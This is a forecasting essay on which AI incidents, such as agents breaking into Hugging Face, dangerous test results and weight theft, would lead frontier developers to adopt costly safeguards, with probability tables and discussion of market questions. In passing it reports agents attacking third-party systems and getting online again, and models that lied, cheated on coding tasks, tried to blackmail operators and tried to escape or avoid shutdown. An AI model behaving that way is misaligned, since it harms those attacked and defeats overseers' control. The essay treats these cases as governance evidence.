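| Condition | Meaning | Does it predict a company's own action? |
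|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Yes |
| Timely | It happens while there is still time to act | Yes, though a company needs less time |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Partly, through pressure from outside |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly, before people get used to it | Partly, since lawsuits can build up for years |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Sometimes |
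| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Yes, if they blame this company's AI |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Only if the company stands to lose something |
| Response available | A worked-out policy is ready and has advocates | Yes, in the form of a finished fix |

The conditions about public feeling matter most for governments. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, led to queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House. A 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more impressive, but few people outside the security field remember it.

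A company can add safeguards without a harmful or surprising event. Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 because of a test result that its safety framework had anticipated, before anyone had been hurt. Surprise probably did contribute to OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model.

The list leaves out what matters most to a company: the cost of the fix, how much it expects to lose by doing nothing, and whether a rival would gain while it paused. A forecast of what a developer will do should give these more weight than how shocking an incident is. Shock still matters when it prompts someone with power over the company to act, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting did with Canadian ministers.

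Backlash is the least predictable condition, because a disaster can also strengthen the case for building AI faster. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

*Warning shots a theory* objects to comparing AI with past disasters because politicians could usually wait for those disasters without risking their own lives. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so politicians who understood this would act before any catastrophe, much as governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

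This is a fair warning about forecasts for governments, but it is less convincing for companies, because some of their leaders have talked about the danger for years and kept building. Common Dreams quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", though great companies would come first. Altman may have been half joking, but he helped to found OpenAI that year. It still seems better to forecast a developer's next decision from what it stands to lose, and past companies faced the same kind of choice.

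### Writing a question that someone can resolve

A forecast can be right or wrong only if people can later agree on what happened, which is harder than it sounds. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a bet on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and asks whether it would count if he missed a meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

The AI researcher Leo Gao tried to define "warning shot" in *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. To count, a single event, rather than an accumulation of smaller ones, had to make several major AI organisations sharply change direction at the same time and put much more effort into alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. As evidence, Gao would accept a public statement that called the event a warning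 shot and announced new priorities, or a sudden shift in published research.

Requiring several organisations to change course makes the question's condition much harder to meet, but the answer more informative. One company may change course for private reasons, such as a new chief executive or an approaching share sale. If three change course in the same month and cite the same event, that event is probably the cause.

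The wording still left gaps. It required "more than 2" organisations and also at least two from a list: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta's AI research group, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, a research institute in Beijing. Together, these conditions seem to require three organisations, at least two of them listed, but one trader thought two were enough. The list counts Google and DeepMind separately, although Google owns DeepMind, and omits Anthropic. Another participant wondered whether OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might qualify. Someone replied that the wait continued a gradual trend and that no single event had caused it.

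The probability on Manifold was 16% in April 2025 and 18% that December. It deserves only modest weight, because about 70 people had traded and none risked real money. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by someone who had used the site daily for over a year, describes the site's value as mainly "a weird form of social media".

The Hugging Face break-in came three months before the deadline and is a good test of the wording. OpenAI called it a warning shot, paused some research and announced wider monitoring, so OpenAI probably counts as one organisation that meets the condition. The case for a second is weak. Meta blamed its own incident on a contractor, and Google's published tests continued earlier work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations after the break-in, but its purpose was to share tools for defending software.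 OpenAI's decision to stop training on the live internet doesn't add a second organisation, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) dates TechCrunch's report of it to 23 October, three days after the deadline.

On that reading of the public record, the break-in led to a sharp change at only one organisation, so it did not meet Gao's test. This is not the market's official result. Gao had reserved the right to decide that by judgement if the facts were ambiguous.

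A question about one company is easier to settle, but it needs to be worded just as carefully. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% in May 2026, with three traders. A yes required a concrete step, such as halting training, and an explicit statement that safety was the main reason. OpenAI's pauses that summer look like the kind of event it was about. But the company also had to have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or yearly revenue above $50 billion, and OpenAI wasn't yet publicly traded. Investors had valued it far above $100 billion, so the answer could depend on whether a private valuation counts as market capitalisation.

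At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* warned traders that its creator would resolve it in "opinionated ways", so its price of 23% is partly a forecast of one person's opinion.

A good forecasting question about a safeguard would specify the company, the kind of incident, the change, the public document that would prove the change, and a deadline. It would also require the change to still be in force six months later, a test that most of Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations would have failed. It would not depend on whether the incident caused the change, because that can take historians years to establish.

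Leaving out the cause creates another problem, because companies also add safeguards when nothing has gone wrong. If a developer adds one every 90 days on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in any 90-day period is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A forecaster who gives a 65% chance of a new safeguard within 90 days of an incident is predicting that the incident will have almost no effect. The question has to name a change that the company would rarely make without an incident, such as pausing training.

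### Few cases, close together

A forecaster has little data to work with, even when the questions are careful. If three of ten comparable incidents led to a safeguard, the base rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. That calculation also treats the ten incidents as independent, but many of the chatbot cases were not, because the same attorneys general and FTC inquiry pressured several companies at once.

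Companies also change. Twitter's record before 2022 was a poor guide to what it would do under Elon Musk, and Anthropic's promise to pause would have affected any forecast made before February 2026, when the company dropped it. Better monitoring can also change the share of incidents that lead to a new safeguard. OpenAI's new system should catch more minor incidents, most of which won't need one, so that share could fall even if the company takes each incident more seriously.

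Incidents can also come too close together to separate. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* shows that OpenAI itself had trouble telling them apart. On 19 July 2026, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

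Someone counting incidents on 19 July would have recorded two, but on 21 July only one. OpenAI's incidents of May, July and September 2026 are similarly hard to count. They can be treated as three incidents, two of which led to safeguards, or as one episode that did.

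## Which incidents are most likely to move frontier AI developers next?

Before the end of 2027, frontier AI developers are most likely to adopt costly safeguards because of their own test results or because their agents attack someone else's systems. Both are likely, and developers already know how to respond to them. A biological attack or a theft of model weights would probably lead developers to adopt such safeguards too, but either is much less likely to happen, and to become public, by then.

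### The forecasts

The percentages in the table are original forecasts made on 5 December 2026, and none of them comes from a survey or a market. They follow these rules:

- The first percentage is the chance that the incident happens and becomes public by 31 December 2027. The other two assume that it does.
- A safeguard is costly if it takes away something that customers or the company's researchers could do before, or adds a running expense that the company puts a figure on. It must take effect within 90 days of the incident becoming public and still be in force six months later.
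- Rivals follow if at least two other frontier developers add a similar safeguard within a year. They don't have to mention the incident, so some of them would have acted anyway.

| Incident | Happens by end of 2027 | Developer acts within 90 days | Two rivals follow within a year | Likely safeguard | Closest precedent | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test crosses a capability threshold | 90% | 85% | 50% | Restricted release, tighter controls during development | Astra, 2026 | A developer loosens its threshold instead |
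| Developer's agent attacks a third party | 80% | 60% | 30% | More monitoring, less access for agents | Hugging Face, 2026 | An equally serious break-in leads only to repairs |
| AI-enabled attack disrupts an essential service | 15% | 50% | 40% | Hacking abilities limited to vetted users | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The developer bans the attackers and leaves access alone |
| Theft or leak of model weights | 12% | 60% | 35% | Fewer staff with access to weights | Microsoft email intrusion, 2023 | Researchers keep the same access |
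| Biological misuse | 5% | 70% | 55% | Identity checks for advanced biology | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The developer calls its existing filters sufficient |
| First large fine | 15% | 35% | 30% | Whatever the regulator orders | YouTube, 2019 | A fine without an order changes a product |
| Large verdict over a user's death | 25% | 20% | 35% | Stricter defaults for teenagers and users in crisis | Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, 2026 | The loser changes its product before appealing |
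| Loss of insurance or a major customer | 15% | 15% | 10% | Better controls for business customers | OpenAI's data policy, 2023 | A developer restricts a model to win back cover |
| Published demonstration of misbehaviour | Almost certain | 5% | 3% | Extra filters | Firesheep, 2010 | Several of the next ten lead to costly safeguards |

A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 60%, so the last column describes events that would cast doubt on the reasoning. Multiplying the first two percentages gives the chance that an incident both happens and moves the developer, which is about 77% for a test result and 48% for an agent's attack. Apart from demonstrations, which happen often, no other row exceeds 8%.

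Under these rules, OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 would not count, because it ended. Its decision to cut off internet access during training would not count either, because it came 94 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The wider monitoring would probably count if it stays in place.

### Test results and agents

The test row covers cases where a developer announces that a model has reached a new level of dangerous capability, or that the developer can't rule this out. Such findings led to restrictions on Claude Opus 4 and Astra, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Outsiders usually learn of a result only when the company announces a safeguard along with it. A company that wanted to avoid adding a safeguard could interpret a doubtful result leniently and not disclose it, so the case would be missing from the record.

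The forecast is no higher than 85% because companies can change their own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework also has no level above Critical, and the company has already said it can't rule out that Astra is at that level in cybersecurity. A model that is better at hacking might therefore not cross a new threshold.

Rivals are fairly likely to follow because their models tend to reach the same abilities within months, and they then face the same question in their own tests. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.

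Another attack by a developer's own agents looks likely because there were so many in 2026. Axios reported in August that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Anthropic published an account of three on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on a security incident of its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites both documents.

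The forecast is only 60% because the developers responded differently. OpenAI paused work and expanded its monitoring, while Anthropic said its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A repeat at OpenAI would look worse in court, since California already argues that the first attack was foreseeable, but OpenAI has fewer obvious safeguards left to add. The forecast for rivals is only 30% because none is known to have matched OpenAI's measures.

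### Hackers, thieves and terrorists

An attack on essential services counts only if it interrupts power, water, fuel or hospital care for at least 100,000 people for a day, and the authorities or the developer confirm that a frontier developer's model helped. Attackers can avoid that confirmation by using models they download and run themselves. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had played a part.

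If investigators named the model the attackers used, its developer could copy what Anthropic already does. Anthropic sells a version of its best model with strong limits on hacking and makes organisations apply for the less restricted version. The developer and its rivals could plausibly respond quickly in the same way, but the chance is no higher than 50% because blocking the attackers' accounts would cost much less.

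In a theft of weights, unlike most incidents in this record, the developer suffers much of the loss. That would give the developer a strong reason to limit which employees can access the weights, even though this slows research. Microsoft had a similar reason to act after the 2023 intrusion and still took four months to launch its security programme, which would miss the 90-day limit. Rivals might tighten their own security without telling anyone, so the forecast for them may understate their response.

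In *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, six people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 65% chance that a frontier lab's weights would be stolen or leaked before 2030. The figure was the same in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* the following August. Spread evenly over the period, that implies about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. The table gives a lower figure, 12%, because a company may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet.

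Biological misuse means an official finding that a frontier model substantially helped someone make, or try to make, a biological weapon. This would be hard to establish, because nothing in a pathogen shows that AI helped design it, and a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models. After such a finding, though, a developer would struggle to defend leaving access unchanged. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so checking their identities would cost little revenue. The checks would mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists.

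### Courts, regulators and customers

A jury award of at least $10 million over a user's death is quite possible, given how many cases are pending, but companies often settle first. Companies have tended to act before a verdict or long after it. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Meta lost two verdicts in March 2026 and agreed to time limits for teenagers five months later, during another trial. A company that has just lost usually appeals, and may not want to change the feature it is defending. In the table, rivals are more likely to act than the company that lost, but only because they have a year to do so, and new state laws and their own lawsuits will also put pressure on them during that time.

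A fine of at least $100 million would matter less than the order attached to it, because a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars could pay and carry on as before. YouTube took about four months to make changes after the FTC's order, and courts can suspend an order during an appeal, so 90 days is a tight limit for a company to change its practices.

Insurers have little leverage, since OpenAI's insurance cover is tiny compared with the money it has raised. A large customer can have much more, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared that no military contractor or supplier could do any business with the company. *Mantic Monday* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the data centres Anthropic uses, and that at least two of them have military contracts. Taken literally, the order could have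 stopped Anthropic from being a frontier developer, though Anthropic disputed the literal reading.

Anthropic kept its restrictions when the government tried to have them removed, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to a customer that wanted more safeguards. Cloud providers could probably get developers to adopt almost any safeguard by making it a condition of supplying computing power, but there is no sign that they plan to.

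Published demonstrations come last because there have been so many. *Will there be warning shots?* lists models that lied, cheated on coding problems, tried to blackmail their operators in tests and tried to escape from the servers they ran on. It says developers usually respond by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The 5% applies to each demonstration, so ten with independent effects would have about a 40% chance of leading to at least one costly safeguard. The probability would be higher for a demonstration that let anyone easily misuse a model, as Firesheep let people easily take over others' Facebook accounts.

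### What surveys and markets add

Surveys provide more evidence about whether disasters will happen than about how companies would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collects forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by then.

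Metaculus users were much more pessimistic, giving a 40% chance in October 2025 to an AI malfunction before 2032 that kills at least 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage. This event is more serious than the survey's, over roughly the same period, so it should be less likely, but their estimate is more than twice as high. At least one of the groups must be badly wrong. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 45% chance to a smaller disaster, causing $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, by the end of 2027.

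Traders have also struggled to predict whether companies will pause. A contract on the US exchange Kalshi pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Its price implied a 13% chance in June 2026, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. On a plain reading of the contract's terms, OpenAI met them the next month.

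By October some traders had moved in the opposite direction. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the odds on 10 October, but Anthropic is not known to have paused. An earlier and stricter question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, was about halting all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Its 82 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and none of the companies did so.

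There is little evidence about how well anyone makes conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow an event that may never happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, and by the table's figures, only three or four of the nine incidents will happen in time.

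### Would anyone recognise a warning shot?

If an AI system running intensive care equipment began killing patients in many hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and much of the public would have lost interest before investigators found the common cause. Poor records make a common cause harder to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes it hard to compare them or learn from them. Even with good records, the cause can take time to identify. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in until four days after the victim went public, although it had records of what they were doing.

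This is a good reason to doubt that an AI-assisted pandemic would change much, and is why biological misuse has such a low first percentage. It matters less for the two most likely incidents, because a developer knows whose model it has just tested, and agents attacking from its own computers leave records there.

A successful attack may also strengthen the case for building more AI. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of a cyber operation. Anthropic replied that the abilities that helped the attackers also made the model crucial for defence. Similarly, the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957 and led their government to spend far more on science and education.

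The defence argument has some merit, because defenders did use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. But the argument affects which safeguard a developer would choose more than whether the developer would choose one. A company that says defenders need its model can still check who they are, which is why the table gives vetted access as the likely response to an attack on essential services. If the question were whether the developer would stop building better hacking models, 5% would be a more sensible forecast than 50%.

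People can also get used to incidents that happen repeatedly. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that AI escape attempts will become more competent so gradually that people will be used to them by the time one succeeds. It compares this with COVID-19, which killed millions of people but did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Cybercrime may follow the same course, because a steady rise in losses doesn't create a single shocking event. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect about $50 billion in 2028 if AI progresses rapidly.

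Even enormous harm might not change committed sceptics' minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared the views of 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 0.1%. A series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate to only 0.25%. It would rise more, to 1%, if evaluators found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The study doesn't show that sceptics would oppose safeguards, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still want strict rules after 100,000 deaths.

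The 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) gave a 69% chance that governments' policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient.

Repeated incidents have sometimes led a company to respond more strongly, as OpenAI did when an agent got online again in September 2026. Familiarity with such incidents is a bigger obstacle to rivals following the company's example, because one company's incident stands out less when every major developer has had one.

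Preparation is the best answer to all three objections. OpenAI's framework, for example, led the company to impose restrictions when it was uncertain about Astra. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests similar rules for governments against real incidents. It cites EU financial regulations that count incidents with the same underlying cause together, so several small failures can meet a threshold that none would meet alone. Under such a rule, OpenAI's discovery in May and the security incident of 5 July might have forced a wider response before the agents reached Hugging Face.

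However, having a plan ready doesn't guarantee a good response. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the example of the United States, which overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks because some officials already wanted to. After an AI disaster, the people with a plan ready could just as easily be those who want to build AI faster.

### Can laws and lawsuits arrive in time?

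In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

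Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's own model gives February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate. But that estimate covers only one company and is rough. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

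Some of the lags in this record would fit within that time, and others would not:

| Response | Lag | End date if it began on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Astra after its test result | 1 day | 6 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT parental controls after the Raine lawsuit | 34 days | January 2027 |
| US drug law after the first sulfanilamide deaths | 8 months | August 2027 |
| UK children's code, from introduction to compliance | 12 months | December 2027 |
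| States' lawsuit against Meta, from filing to judgment | 34 months | October 2029 |
| The same lawsuit, from filing to the main product changes | 40 months | April 2030 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, a new law modelled on the children's code would take effect around the end of the year in which AI overtakes human researchers. That timing is optimistic because the 12 months exclude the time regulators spent drafting the code. The drug law took eight months only because Congress had already been arguing over a bill for five years. California's case against OpenAI would reach a judgment in September 2029 if it moved at the pace of the states' case against Meta. If AI kept progressing at twice its old speed, it would make more progress in that time than it used to make in five years.

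Governments can act faster with powers they already have. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two already released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU's powers under Article 93 of its AI Act were due to take effect that August. Even so, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Experts who expected a long wait argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

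*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that many people doubt AI will advance so quickly. It also covers Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. The recent record gives some reason to take short timelines seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little. A two-year delay would give a new law time to work, but a lawsuit like the one against Meta would still finish close to the deadline.

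If progress sped up, models would cross the thresholds in companies' own safeguards more often, giving developers more occasions to act. But at twice the old pace, a two-week pause gives up what used to be four weeks of progress, so a developer that paused alone would fall further behind just as the reasons to pause got stronger. The AI Futures Project wants the whole industry to pause together and then reach an international agreement, which would remove much of that disadvantage. Without an agreement, even the year that the table allows for rivals to follow could be too long, because a rival might have its own superhuman researcher within that year.
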